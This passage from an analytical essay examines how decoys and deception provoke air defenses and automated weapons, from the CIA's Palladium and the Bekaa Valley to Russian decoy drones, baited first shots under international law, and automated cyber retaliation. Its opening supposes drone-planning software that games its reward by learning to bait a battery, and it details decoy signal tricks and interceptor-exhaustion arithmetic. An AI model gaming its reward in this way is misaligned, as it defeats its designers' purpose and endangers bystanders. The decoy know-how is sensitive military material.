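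Defenders can train a policy against known attacks, but a new attacker can then train against the improved policy. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) shows why success against old attacks is weak evidence of safety. It tested six defenses against 432 trained attackers, which tamper with what an agent observes instead of playing against it. The most damaging 5 percent of attackers for each defense, about 22, had little overlap with those for the others. An attacker that does badly against one defense may be among the best against another, so a fair test has to tune new attackers for every defense.

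### Could a military system learn to bait?

A military system that trains against a predictable opponent could plausibly learn to bait it. This is an inference from experiments with markets and games, none of which used military software. The experiments are not evidence that any armed force has trained such a system.

Suppose an air force trains software in simulation to plan drone raids. The simulated air defense battery fires at anything that crosses a certain line above a certain speed. The software receives 10 points for each target it hits and loses 1 point for each drone lost. If sending one drone across the line makes the battery use up its ready missiles, and the raid then hits one more target, the sacrifice gains 9 points. The software could find this tactic by trial and error, even though nobody told it to provoke the battery. The penalty for a lost drone plays the same role as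 α in the market maker's reward. Setting it low makes baiting more rewarding, though the designer may think of it only as a choice about acceptable losses.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) collects cases in which reward-driven algorithms earned their reward in ways that defeated its purpose. In the raid example, the reward counts targets and drones but not what happens after the battery fires, so the software would have no incentive to avoid outcomes such as a missile hitting an airliner.

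The operators would probably notice a tactic as simple as sacrificing a drone, and might then use it deliberately. They could more easily miss a slight turn or change of speed that affects only the battery's software, just as an amateur's move in Go affects only KataGo. Each flight would look ordinary, and the operators would mainly see that more raids succeeded.

Several things could prevent this. The real battery may follow a different rule from the simulated one, so the learned bait may fail. Training against many different defenses would reduce the value of a trick that works on only one. Operators could also search the planned flights for suspicious sequences, as Byrd's detector does with orders, but his detector had more than 84,000 labeled examples of spoofing to learn from. An armed force would first need to know what baiting looks like to the defense it is facing.

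## How armed forces provoke air defenses with decoys

Armed forces have deliberately provoked each other's air defenses since at least the early 1960s. Decoys are now part of what the US military calls suppression of enemy air defenses. *Suppression of Enemy Air Defense (SEAD) in Iran's Defense Doctrine* quotes the military's official definition, which covers efforts to "neutralize, destroy, or temporarily degrade" such defenses by destructive or disruptive means.

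Many air defenses are easy to provoke because they rely on radar. A radar finds an aircraft by sending out pulses and timing their echoes, and anyone in range with a suitable receiver can detect those pulses. A missile battery therefore has reason to keep its radar off until it expects to fire. An attacker can use a decoy to make the battery switch on its radar or shoot. The reaction may reveal how the defense works, use up its missiles, or expose the radar to attack.

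### Learning how a defense reacts

In the early 1960s, the CIA was developing Oxcart, a spy plane that it hoped Soviet radars would not detect. The agency needed to know how faint an echo those radars could pick up. Its specially equipped aircraft could measure how strongly the radars transmitted and in which directions, but a radar's receiver is harder to study because it transmits nothing. To measure a receiver's sensitivity, the CIA had to give it something to detect and then find out whether the Soviets had noticed.

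The agency's answer was a project called Palladium, which put false aircraft on Soviet radar screens. S. Eugene Poteat, the engineer who thought of it, describes the method in a memoir, *Scientific and Technical Intelligence* (2014). The equipment received a radar's pulse, held it briefly in a delay line and sent it back. A radar calculates distance from the time between pulse and echo:

distance = (speed of light × time) / 2.

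A radar pulse takes about 667 microseconds to reach an aircraft 100 kilometers away and return. Each extra microsecond of delay moves the blip 150 meters farther out. If the delay shrinks by 1.67 microseconds every second, the blip approaches at 250 meters a second, or 900 kilometers an hour. The strength of the returned signal determines how large the aircraft seems. The team could imitate a plane at any speed and height, with a blip that ranged from nearly invisible to large.

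Finding out which blips the Soviets saw was harder. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted the communications links on which the Soviets reported what they were tracking. The smallest false aircraft in those reports gave a combined measure of the radar's sensitivity and its operators' skill.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the team used Palladium to study the radar of the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile. The plan was as follows:

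1. A US destroyer stays out of sight of the radars near Havana, with only the Palladium antenna above the horizon, and makes an American fighter appear to fly toward Cuba.
2. The early warning radar tracks the false fighter, and the missile crews switch on their SA-2 radars and prepare to fire.
3. A US submarine surfaces in Havana Bay and releases metal spheres of different sizes on balloons, which rise into the false fighter's path.
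4. NSA linguists on the destroyer listen for reports of the spheres. The smallest sphere that the SA-2 operators report shows how small an aircraft they can track.

The false fighter was the bait, since the SA-2 radars would probably have stayed off without it, and the spheres provided the measurement. The plan was risky in the middle of a nuclear crisis because it depended on Soviet missile crews getting ready to fire.

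According to Poteat, the team got its answers, but Cuban fighters also took off to intercept the false aircraft. The Americans kept the blip just ahead of them. When a Cuban pilot radioed that he had the aircraft in sight and was about to shoot it down, Poteat nodded to the engineer at the controls, who switched the blip off.

Palladium fooled the radar, but people made every decision that followed. Operators reported the track, missile crews had a procedure for an approaching aircraft, and a pilot was ready to fire. The pilot also reported seeing a plane that did not exist, so a human observer is an imperfect check on a false signal. The CIA relied on what people on the other side told each other to learn how they reacted. An automatic battery might send no such reports, so a provoker would have to watch its radar emissions and launches instead.

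A real aircraft can serve the same purpose as a decoy. An American RB-47 reconnaissance plane over the Sea of Japan dropped 5,000 feet and quickly climbed back. A nearby NSA station heard the Soviets report the change, which showed that their new Tall King radar could measure height. The maneuver was real, like the purchase of ten shares from Timber Hill to see how far its quotes moved.

*Engineering in the CIA*, an earlier account by Poteat, adds a story about how hard false tracks are to recognize. In August 1964, two US destroyers reported an attack by North Vietnamese torpedo boats, which they had detected only by radar and sonar. Poteat's boss asked him whether the boats were real or whether somebody had spoofed the radar, as Poteat had done to Soviet radars. The fragments of the radar log were inconclusive, so Poteat took the operator's word that there were boats. He later learned of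 severe thunderstorms in the area and concluded that there had been no boats. His two accounts agree about Palladium, but both are his own recollections, and he was proud of the project.

### Decoys over Iran

The American ADM-160, or Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, applies the same principle in a small jet-powered craft that an aircraft releases in flight. It captures a radar's pulses and alters them before sending them back. BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* describes three alterations:

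- Delayed copies of the pulse make the decoy seem longer. The echo from the tail of a 15-meter aircraft arrives about a tenth of a microsecond after the echo from its nose, and the copies imitate that spread.
- A rapid variation in the signal imitates the way a jet engine's spinning parts chop up a radar wave.
- Changes in the signal's strength and polarization, which is the orientation of the radio wave, imitate reflections from the skin of a larger aircraft.

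The decoy's internal design is secret, so BGR explains the technology from a Boeing patent. Palladium gave a blip its size and movement. The newer decoy also imitates features that radars use to identify the type of aircraft, which should make it better at misleading software that labels tracks.

In September 2026, wreckage provided the clearest evidence yet that American forces were using ADM-160 decoys in the conflict with Iran, according to *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026). Newdick and Rogoway link the decoys to efforts to monitor Iran's damaged air defenses.

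*طعمهای در آسمان؛ MALD-J چگونه رادارها را به اشتباه میاندازد؟*, an article on the Iranian news site Tabnak, is more cautious. It distinguishes what the decoy can do from proof that it was used against Iran. It cites a Reuters report that some American bombers flew a deceptive route during the strikes of June 2025, and notes that a decoy can also be a real aircraft, an unmanned one or an electronic signal. Public reports of deception therefore do not identify a particular device.

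Iran also claims to have recovered an American MQM-170 target drone intact. Armed forces normally fly target drones so that their own gunners can practice. In *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, Trevithick (2026) suggests that the drone could be particularly useful for stimulating Iran's air defenses to collect intelligence on them. The navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards said the drone was there to track and identify air defense and electronic warfare systems, according to Press TV's *IRGC Navy captures US MQM-170 drone intact in electronic warfare operation* (2026). The two explanations are consistent, but Trevithick describes only a possible use, and Press TV is Iranian state media.

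The wreckage and the captured drone do not show what happened on the Iranian side. A crew may have switched on a radar, software may have flagged a track, or the defenses may not have reacted at all. The Iranian cases are evidence that armed forces still try to provoke air defenses, but they provide almost no evidence about the role of automation.

Some defenses reveal less when provoked. Iran's short-range Majid system relies on ambushes and uses passive sensors, which detect aircraft without sending out a signal, according to Press TV's *The unseen guardian of Iranian skies* (2026). These sensors therefore give a decoy no pulse to alter and return, and a spy plane no signal to record. A cheap drone flying past might still provoke the Majid into firing, which would presumably give away its position.

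### Exhausting the interceptors

If any incoming object might carry a warhead, the defender has good reason to shoot at all of them. An attacker can exploit this by adding empty decoys, causing even a sensible defender to waste missiles.

American planners explored the idea for nuclear war. According to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, Lincoln Laboratory had begun its first study of penetration aids by 1960. These are decoys and other devices that help a missile get past a defense. The US Air Force accelerated its own work in 1961, as American intelligence updated its estimates of Soviet missile defenses. Those devices have never been used in a nuclear war, but Russia and Ukraine now use decoys against each other's air defenses on a large scale.

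Since 2024, Russia has launched unarmed decoys alongside its armed Shahed and Geran drones, as Maurin (2026) explains in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*. The decoys are foam drones called Gerbera and wooden ones called Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back toward their source, so they resemble armed drones on radar. Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the swarms launched at Ukraine.

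According to Maurin, these decoys cost less than $10,000 each, and a Western interceptor missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has developed cheaper interceptors, such as the $2,500 Sting drone. The table assumes a $10,000 decoy, one interceptor per decoy, and two missile prices from Maurin's range.

| Interceptor | Price | Defender's cost for each dollar spent on the decoy |
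|:---|---:|---:|
| More expensive missile | $3,000,000 | $300 |
| Cheaper missile | $500,000 | $50 |
| Sting drone | $2,500 | $0.25 |

A defender who spends $50 for every $1 the attacker spends can still be right to fire, because he does not know which drones are decoys. If half of them are armed and his missile always hits, a $500,000 missile is worth firing whenever an armed drone would do more than $1 million of damage, and plenty of targets are worth more than that. He does best to keep firing, even though the attacker still gains. Similarly, the belief learners in Wang and colleagues' simulations kept using the order book even though it contained false bids.

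The defender may also run out of missiles before he runs out of money. Suppose a battery has 24 missiles ready, every missile hits, and the crew cannot tell the drones apart. On average, the results are:

| Raid | Armed drones shot down | Armed drones that get through |
|:---|---:|---:|
| 30 armed drones | 24 | 6 |
| 30 armed drones and 30 decoys | 12 | 18 |

The decoys cost $300,000 and let 12 more armed drones through, or $25,000 per additional drone. The attacker could have achieved the same result by sending 12 more armed drones, so in this example decoys are the better purchase only if an armed drone costs more than $25,000, which is two and a half times the price of a decoy.

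Cheap interceptors change the result. The defender could shoot at the whole raid with 60 Sting drones for $150,000, half of what the decoys cost. Even if it took four Stings to bring down each decoy, the defender would spend only as much on it as the attacker did. The defender would still need enough operators, and the Stings would have to reach their targets in time.

Maurin's prices give the cost of the exchange but do not indicate whether software or a crew chose to fire. The defense would run out of missiles the same way in either case. Russia's decoys are therefore better evidence for the economics of provocation than for the weakness of automated defenses.

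Ukraine uses similar tactics. Maurin mentions Spectr, a Ukrainian long-range decoy designed to exhaust Russian air defenses. Dagens' *Ukraine says simple trick is overwhelming Russia’s expensive air defences*, which relays a CNN report, quotes a Ukrainian commander, callsign Vector, who said his side had sent hundreds of decoys: "Some are empty, some carry a combat load." Newer models have jet engines and resemble cruise or ballistic missiles on radar. The planners also hope the decoys will make Russian radars switch on repeatedly and reveal their positions.

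The armed drones make the empty ones believable. If Ukraine sent only empty drones, the Russians could ignore them once they noticed. In Williams and Skrzypacz's model, honest traders' cancellations make spoofers' orders believable in the same way. Spoofers get this cover for free, whereas Ukraine has to pay for its armed drones.

Dagens describes Russian crews, not software, as reacting to the drones. Ukraine's claims have little independent verification. Russian authorities say they intercept most incoming drones, which is consistent with the Ukrainian account because a raid meant to use up missiles succeeds when its drones are intercepted.

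### Destroying a radar that switches on

An anti-radiation missile can also follow a radar's signal back to the antenna. Poteat recounts that a warning receiver his group developed for the U-2 spy plane became the basis of Wild Weasel, a system for finding and destroying SA-2 sites in North Vietnam. American pilots fired their missiles from close range while dodging missiles from the sites.

When Israel attacked Syrian missile batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley on June 9, 1982, it sent drones ahead of its pilots. In the October 1973 war, the Israeli Air Force had lost 50 aircraft in three days while fighting inside dense Egyptian and Syrian air defenses. Syria began moving missile brigades into the valley in April 1981, and Israel invaded Lebanon three days before the attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Bekaa Valley War* (2002) describes the attack with the help of David Ivry, who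 commanded the Israeli Air Force.

Israeli drones had tested the Syrian batteries' radar and communications frequencies before the war, and aircrews had practiced for months against dummy sites in the Negev desert. On the morning of the attack, drones were following all 19 batteries, including five that had just moved in from the Golan Heights. That afternoon, drones flew in first to get the Syrians to turn on their radars. F-4 Phantoms then fired anti-radiation missiles at the batteries.

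Ivry had to choose when to use jamming, which would have protected his aircraft but also drowned out the signals he wanted to collect. "You cannot jam it when you want to get information," he explained. Jamming can also keep a decoy from working, because a jammed radar may not detect it.

Human crews operated the Syrian radars, and a decision by their commanders probably made them easier to provoke. When the Israeli force took off, the Syrians ordered their own fighters to land. According to Ivry, they thought this would give them a "free-fire zone" where they could shoot at anyone who flew. With less reason to fear hitting a friendly plane, the crews could react to almost any track. An automatic battery would also become easier to bait if its owner lowered its threshold for the same reason.

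The drones' contribution is difficult to judge. The Israelis already knew where every battery was, so they did not need radar signals to find them, but their anti-radiation missiles needed a signal to follow. Without the drones, the Syrians might not have switched on their radars until the Phantoms came into view, and the pilots would have had to take the risk of provoking them. Rehearsal, electronic warfare and good communications also helped.

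Even the basic results are uncertain. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Israel destroyed all 19 Syrian batteries within two hours. Clary (1988), in *The Bekaa Valley*, a student report for a US Air Force college, gives 17 of 19 in ten minutes. The Jerusalem Post's *Operation Mole Cricket 19* gives 15 of 19 and says the details are still classified. All three describe an overwhelming Israeli success, but the public record lacks the detail needed to reconstruct how each Syrian crew reacted.

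About two weeks after the defeat, Syria moved more batteries into Lebanon, and a missile fired from inside Syria shot down an Israeli Phantom in an ambush. Ivry ordered an immediate strike, which he believes hit three of the four batteries. Syria had hidden the batteries in villages, and the Israelis waited for them to come out. Ivry says that Syria and Iraq later bought Scud missiles because they no longer expected to stop Israel's air force in the sky.

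A crew that knows about anti-radiation missiles can leave its radar off. These missiles then have no signal to follow, but the battery cannot use the radar to guide its own missiles either. The attacker still gets much of what he wanted, because the crew's fear has temporarily degraded the defense.

### Aiming deception at software

In January 2025, Édouard Maurin was in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, and his unit did not know whether Ukrainians still held a nearby trench. Knowing the Russians were listening, he pretended on the radio to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person, apparently a prisoner, leaving a bunker to check the trench, which the Russians had taken. Like the false fighter off Cuba, Maurin's lie prompted people to reveal what they knew or controlled.

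He now argues that military deception should target the enemy commander as well as the automated chain that senses objects, classifies them and supports decisions, and that chain's speed. He judges a decoy by whether the enemy spends more on engaging it than the deceiver spent on making it, and by whether it gives the deceiver more freedom to act.

Maurin presents the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, since the reaction he observed at Pokrovsk was human. He adds that not every targeting chain is automated. He has a commercial interest in the idea because he founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys.

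The proposal is plausible. A classifier that has not been trained on a particular decoy may label it as real. Once engineers train the classifier on confirmed examples, it will label the same signature as fake. Even a rejected decoy may take up computing capacity or an analyst's attention. Maurin describes these effects as hypotheses.

Suppose the battery in the 24-missile example has better classification software, which correctly recognizes 20 of the 30 decoys and never mistakes an armed drone for a decoy. The battery then faces 40 objects that look dangerous, 30 of them armed. On average it shoots down 18 armed drones and 12 get through, compared with the 18 that would get through without the software. The attacker still spends $300,000 on decoys, but each additional armed drone that gets through because of them now costs $50,000 instead of $25,000. If the software sometimes mistakes an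 armed drone for a decoy, the attacker regains part of the lost advantage.

The cases in this section do not show that automated defenses are easy to bait, because none combines a deliberate provocation with an automatic decision to fire. Poteat's false fighter and Israel's drones were deliberate provocations, but human crews responded to them. The Patriot batteries that mistook allied jets for enemy targets in 2003 were largely automatic, but nobody had provoked them.

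The older cases remain relevant to automated defenses because human crews also follow rules. In Cuba, the CIA expected the missile crews to switch on and prepare to fire after the early warning radar tracked an aircraft. That sequence would be easy to program. An automated system would react faster than a crew and would not hesitate on a hunch, as Stanislav Petrov did. It would also keep reacting after the tenth empty drone unless its designers had planned for that.

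Once somebody has identified a decoy, software has an advantage over crews because an update could reach every battery, while crews have to learn from training or experience. Wreckage is valuable because it can provide data for such an update. If Iran really has an intact American target drone, its engineers can measure the drone's radar signature and add it to their training data. That would help them against other drones of the same kind, but less against the ADM-160, which creates its signature electronically and can imitate a different aircraft on the next flight.

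## Provoking a first shot in a crisis

Over Ukraine, a decoy succeeds when the other side wastes a missile on it. Before a war starts, provoking a shot may matter more than using up a missile, because a country whose weapon fires first may lose its legal claim to self-defense and the support of its public. An opponent may therefore want that weapon to fire even if it hits nothing of military value.

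Leys describes a crisis as a period of high tension and increased military activity before either side has launched an armed attack. He argues that the legality of a first strike affects what happens next, partly through public opinion. People who believe another country has attacked them unlawfully are more willing to fight, while people who think their own leaders broke the law are more likely to oppose a war.

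Leys's example is the American killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani in January 2020. Opponents of further escalation argued that the US government had not shown that Soleimani posed an imminent threat. When Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, the United States did not respond in kind. Leys thinks public doubts about the legality of the killing played some part in that decision but admits nobody can know how much. The Iranian missiles also killed nobody, which made restraint easier.

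### A radar on a school

Leys defines spoofing and behavioral hacking as an adversary's efforts to trigger an undesirable reaction from an AI system. In a crisis, that reaction could be to fire the first shot.

He starts from the 2014 war in Gaza. He cites Shamir and Hecht, who write that Hamas fired rockets from places such as schools and hospitals "to provoke retaliatory fire". But a rocket is itself an attack, so it may strengthen Israel's claim to self-defense. In Leys's scenario, Hamas gets the retaliation without the rocket:

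1. Israel has a Harpy drone in the air, searching for hostile radars.
2. Hamas switches on a targeting radar on the roof of a school but fires nothing.
3. The Harpy detects the signal and dives into the radar.
4. Israel has fired the first shot, and it has hit a school.

Leys calls this "entirely conceivable" but does not claim that it has happened. A Harpy can strike first only if Israeli commanders launch it before the fighting starts, and a cautious commander could keep it on the ground. But Paul Scharre, whom Leys cites, thinks countries that normally avoid autonomous weapons may be more likely to use them in a crisis, because this puts fewer soldiers at risk. A missile battery near a border may be easier to bait than a Harpy, since its owner has good reason to keep it ready throughout a crisis.

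### Self-defense before an attack

The UN Charter allows a country to use force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization. Article 51 recognizes the right to self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a country must wait to be attacked first. Yoram Dinstein reads Article 51 as ruling out preventive force. Thomas Franck thought it absurd to make a country wait for a strike that might decide the war.

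Leys sides with the majority of experts, who accept a narrow right to anticipatory self-defense under the Caroline standard. The standard is named after an American ship that British forces destroyed in 1837. In an 1842 letter about the case, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A country has a weaker legal case if it strikes because a rival's plans will soon lead to an attack, and a weaker one still if it cannot say when or where the attack would come.

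Under this standard, the threat itself must leave no time for deliberation, as a missile seconds away would. An automated weapon does not meet the standard just by reacting quickly. A Harpy that detects a radar signal will dive at once even if its owner could safely have waited an hour. It is also an expendable drone with nobody on board, so the need to protect it is hardly overwhelming.

A country that claims self-defense has to prove the facts behind its claim. The International Court of Justice confirmed this in its 2003 judgment on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, and called the requirement that the force be necessary "strict and objective". Leys compares that objective standard with two alternatives. Applied to the school, and assuming that the radar had no missile connected to it, they give these results:

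| Standard | Question for the court | Problem for Israel |
|:---|:---|:---|
| Objective | Was an attack under way? | There was no attack, so the claim fails. |
| Subjective | Did Israel believe that an attack was under way? | The Harpy struck before any person had formed a belief. |
| Mixed | Did Israel believe it, and was the belief reasonable? | Nobody had a belief, so the court could only ask whether the Harpy's rule was reasonable. |

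Leys expects autonomous weapons to push courts toward the objective standard. A court can ask a soldier why she fired, but nobody can yet get a complete and understandable explanation from a sophisticated AI system. That shift would favor a provoker, because under a purely objective standard a country that fell for an excellent deception is in the same position as one that fired carelessly.

Mistakes are generally no excuse either. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes, relying on reports from the ship's computerized Aegis defense system, mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for a military aircraft and shot it down. Leys finds little support in international law for a right to mistaken self-defense, so a country should expect to be responsible when its autonomous weapon makes a similar error. Nobody had baited the Vincennes, but baiting would have left the legal problem much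 the same.

When an enemy missile system locks on to a piloted aircraft, the pilot may fire first, because the law may treat the attack as already in progress. Israel could try to make the same argument for the Harpy, but the drone destroys both the radar and itself, so Israel would have no evidence of the signal unless another Israeli unit had recorded the drone's data. Leys proposes that such weapons transmit their data before they strike. The record could prove that Hamas had put a radar on the school, which might help Israel with public opinion, but it would not prove that an attack was under way if the radar had no missile.

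The provoker can also choose what to threaten. Force in self-defense must be proportionate to the attack. Leys suggests that if an attack endangers only an autonomous weapon, the weapon may have to hold its fire when shooting back would endanger people. A provoker could therefore threaten only a drone, from a crowded place, and gain a stronger grievance if the drone fires. The law on this is unsettled, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide by legal experts to international law in cyberspace, assumes that an attack on property alone can count as an armed attack.

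### Whose attack it was

Unlike a country whose soldiers fired first, a baited country could argue that the shot was not its own act, because an outsider had manipulated the weapon and no commander had intended the strike. Leys expects governments to argue this because it is in their interest, but he leaves open whether it is correct. The argument conflicts with the widely held view that commanders are responsible for the weapons they use in war.

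The law may also limit what the provoker can do after the machine fires. In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a country commits an armed attack if it sends armed bands across a border, but not if it only supplies weapons to them. Leys asks whether an autonomous weapon that fires without a direct human order is more like the armed band or the supplied weapons. If a court treated it as equipment, the country it hit might have no right to respond with force, and a provoker who wanted a legal excuse for war would not have one.

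Leys admits that readers may find this conclusion hard to accept. He supports it with cases in which the court declined to treat damage from naval mines as grounds for self-defense. But in the oil platforms judgment, the court did not rule out that mining a single military ship could justify self-defense. A court could also decide based on the amount of damage, or treat a small attack by a machine like a minor border clash, which makes a country responsible without giving the other side a right to self-defense.

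Governments can also use a claim of error to avoid a war. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump said he found it hard to believe that the attack was intentional and suggested that someone "loose and stupid" had made a mistake. A malfunctioning or manipulated weapon is an even easier explanation, since no officer has to take the blame. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, has proposed that a country should pay compensation for serious harm its autonomous weapons cause, without having to accept moral blame. Leys would extend that idea to mistaken first shots, so a payment could settle a baited shot if both governments want to avoid a war.

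### Making two other countries fight

Catalytic escalation occurs when a third party deliberately draws two governments into a war that neither wants. During the Cold War, strategists worried mainly that a small or new nuclear power would set off a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union. James Johnson notes in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that no catalytic nuclear war has ever occurred.

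Johnson (2021), in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that catalytic nuclear war, which many people considered unworkable, is becoming more plausible because a terrorist group or another outsider without nuclear weapons could try to cause a nuclear war just by changing what a nuclear-armed government believes.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* lists catalytic escalation, along with accidental and inadvertent escalation, as an "unintentional" route to nuclear conflict. The war is unintentional for the two countries that end up fighting, but the third party that provokes it intends it.

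Johnson's closest real case comes from 2016. A website called AWD News published a crude fake report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons if Pakistan interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defense minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded on Twitter with a veiled nuclear threat, reminding Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. A denial from the Israeli Ministry of Defense was enough to expose the report as fiction. It is unclear whether the website wanted to cause a conflict or just attract readers.

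Johnson also describes three scenarios that he labels as fictional:

| Forged signal | Forger | Reaction |
|:---|:---|:---|
| A cyber operation that looks to each of two states like the other's work | A group that is not a state | One state attacks the other to preempt an expected strike. |
| False satellite images or location data showing one state's mobile nuclear launchers on the move | An unnamed third party | The rival state launches what it believes is a preemptive strike. |
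| A fake video of commanders planning a first strike, leaked into a rival's AI-assisted intelligence system | Hackers working for another state | The rival strikes, and the state in the video escalates in turn. |

The forged signals in these scenarios mislead a government, which then decides to attack. They are therefore closer to Édouard Maurin's false radio call at Pokrovsk than to a decoy that draws fire from an automatic battery.

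Johnson calls the version in the first row a double-sided catalytic attack. The forger needs to fool only one of the two states, because the other will have a real grievance once it comes under attack. Suppose each state independently has a 10 percent chance of believing the forgery and attacking. The chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.9² = 19 percent, almost twice the chance from targeting only one. But targeting both makes exposure more likely. If the two governments share information, each will learn that the other has suffered an attack it cannot explain, and both may suspect an outsider.

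Whether the two governments share what they know depends on how much time they have and how much they trust each other. Johnson expects leaders in a crisis to assume the worst about each other and to investigate a cyberattack less carefully. A policy of launching missiles on warning of an attack would leave them even less time. He also describes better outcomes, in which software detects the forgery or the accused government convinces the other through diplomatic channels that the report is false.

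### Automatic retaliation in computer networks

Forging the origin of an attack is easier in a computer network than on a battlefield. An attacker can break into a computer in another country and launch the attack from there. The victim can see which computer sent the traffic, but not who controlled it. A program that automatically strikes back at that computer may therefore hit a country that had no part in the attack.

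In August 2014, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), told Wired magazine that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind. According to the Wired article, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014), the program would constantly search internet traffic for patterns that indicate known or suspected attacks. It would block an attack from entering the country and then "automatically fire back, with no human involvement". Programs had detected and blocked attacks for decades, but the automatic counterattack was new.

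Snowden objected that an attacker could choose the program's target. IT World Canada quotes his example of somebody in China who makes an attack appear to come from Russia. "And then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital," he said. "What happens next?" Reuters' *Cyber war program 'MonsterMind' could ignite accidental conflicts, warns Edward Snowden* (2014) reports his warning that the program could hurt countries caught in the middle. The attacker in this example might only be trying to hide, but a provoker could use the same method to make the United States attack Russia.

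The public evidence for MonsterMind is thin. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* described the program as still "in the works", and the Associated Press (2014) reported that the NSA declined to comment on specifics. Zetter (2014), in Wired, called the details "scant" and said that the system "could be used" for retaliatory strikes, not that it would always retaliate. Snowden's claim is evidence that a former insider thought the agency was building such a program, but not that the program ever worked or fired at anyone.

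Forging an attack's origin is much more useful against a program that retaliates than against one that only blocks, even if MonsterMind never existed in the form Snowden described. A program that wrongly blocks traffic from a Russian hospital cuts a connection that an engineer can restore. A program that attacks the hospital's computers may harm patients and give Russia a reason to retaliate.

There is nevertheless pressure to automate retaliation. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) report growing interest among security professionals in counterattacks, particularly after damage to critical infrastructure. They say that government procedures for responding to physical attacks are too slow for this. They also cite Robert Axelrod's 1981 finding that tit-for-tat is a robust and effective strategy. In tit-for-tat, a player starts peacefully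 and then copies the other player's last move.

Tit-for-tat requires each player to know who made the last move. In the table, countries B and C both follow it automatically. A third country forges either one attack on B, which B blames on C, or an attack on each of them, which they blame on each other.

| Round | One forgery: B | One forgery: C | Two forgeries: B | Two forgeries: C |
|---:|:---|:---|:---|:---|
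| 1 | Strikes | Waits | Strikes | Strikes |
| 2 | Waits | Strikes | Strikes | Strikes |
| 3 | Strikes | Waits | Strikes | Strikes |
| 4 | Waits | Strikes | Strikes | Strikes |

A single forgery makes the two countries take turns striking each other until somebody changes the rule. Two forgeries make both countries strike in every round. The third country does not need to do anything after round 1, because every later strike is real. Actual programs would probably be less rigid, but the example shows why correct attribution matters more as retaliation becomes more automatic.

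Feldman and his co-authors note that an attacker can manipulate adaptable detection software by learning which inputs lead it to wrong results. The attacker can make it raise a flood of false alarms about harmless traffic while making dangerous traffic harder to detect. If the software also retaliates, each false alarm could lead to an attack on somebody. They also warn that a weapon that starts a conflict may implicate the government that activated it in war crimes, and that adversaries "will try to use that weakness".

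In January 2026, scholars still treated a machine's decision to go to war as something yet to happen. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, write that a country could in effect delegate the start of a war to a machine through automated responses to cyberattacks or an unplanned escalation between autonomous aircraft or submarines. They call AI's more direct contributions to decisions about war "imminent and inevitable", whether a system acts by itself or advises leaders.

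### Deceiving the people who decide

A provoker might do better to deceive those leaders than to trick a weapon. The philosopher David Danks makes a related argument in IEEE Spectrum, beginning with adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make an AI system misread it. Researchers have made image software classify a turtle as a rifle, and a few pieces of tape have made self-driving cars swerve into the wrong lane or ignore a stop sign.

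Such attacks take careful preparation, so they might be rare in ordinary life. Danks thinks armed forces cannot count on that, because their opponents have the time, energy and ability to construct deceptive inputs. Armed forces also especially want to use robots in places too dangerous for soldiers, and those are often the places where the enemy has the most control over what the robots' sensors detect.

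Danks recommends keeping people involved in operating weapons, since a person can easily see that a turtle is not a rifle. This should work against manipulations that affect only software, but it offers less protection against a signal that would fool anyone. The Cuban pilot in 1962 was an independent human check, yet he confirmed the false track by reporting that he saw the CIA's false aircraft.

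Danks notes that it can be hard to predict exactly how an AI system will respond to an adversarial attack. He rightly sees this as a source of instability, but it is also a drawback for a provoker who wants a battery to fire at a particular aircraft and needs a predictable response. An ordinary decoy that reliably looks like a missile may be better bait than a strange pattern with uncertain effects.

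Danks is more worried about the systems that armed forces use for intelligence and surveillance. These process too much data for people to check, so a deceptive input may distort a leader's understanding of events without anyone noticing. Nuclear weapons are his extreme example. Even if no country lets a machine decide to launch them, AI may help produce the warning on which a president acts. If a deceptive input triggers that warning, a human still makes the final decision, as many safety proposals require, but based on false information.

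One answer would be to make the software show its evidence. Danks gives three reasons why this may fail:

- Requiring explanations limits the choice of models and may therefore reduce performance.
- Some sensors do their own analysis and pass on only what seems unusual, so the original image may no longer exist.
- Leaders may not have time to examine the evidence.

His argument is about what could happen, and his examples come from image software and self-driving cars, not attacks on military intelligence. But the conditions he describes already exist in part. Erskine and Miller report that AI systems contribute indirectly to decisions about war by collecting and analyzing intelligence. Contractors have also reportedly tested software that predicts acts of military aggression.

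The false radar report from the Gulf of Tonkin in August 1964 shows how much damage bad information can do without any AI. Nobody had forged the signals, which Eugene Poteat later blamed on thunderstorms. Congress authorized President Lyndon Johnson to use force in Southeast Asia three days after the report and five days after a real attack on one of the same destroyers. The false report helped the government take the country into a long war, which did far more damage than a tricked weapon firing at empty sea would have.

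## When provoking an automated defense pays

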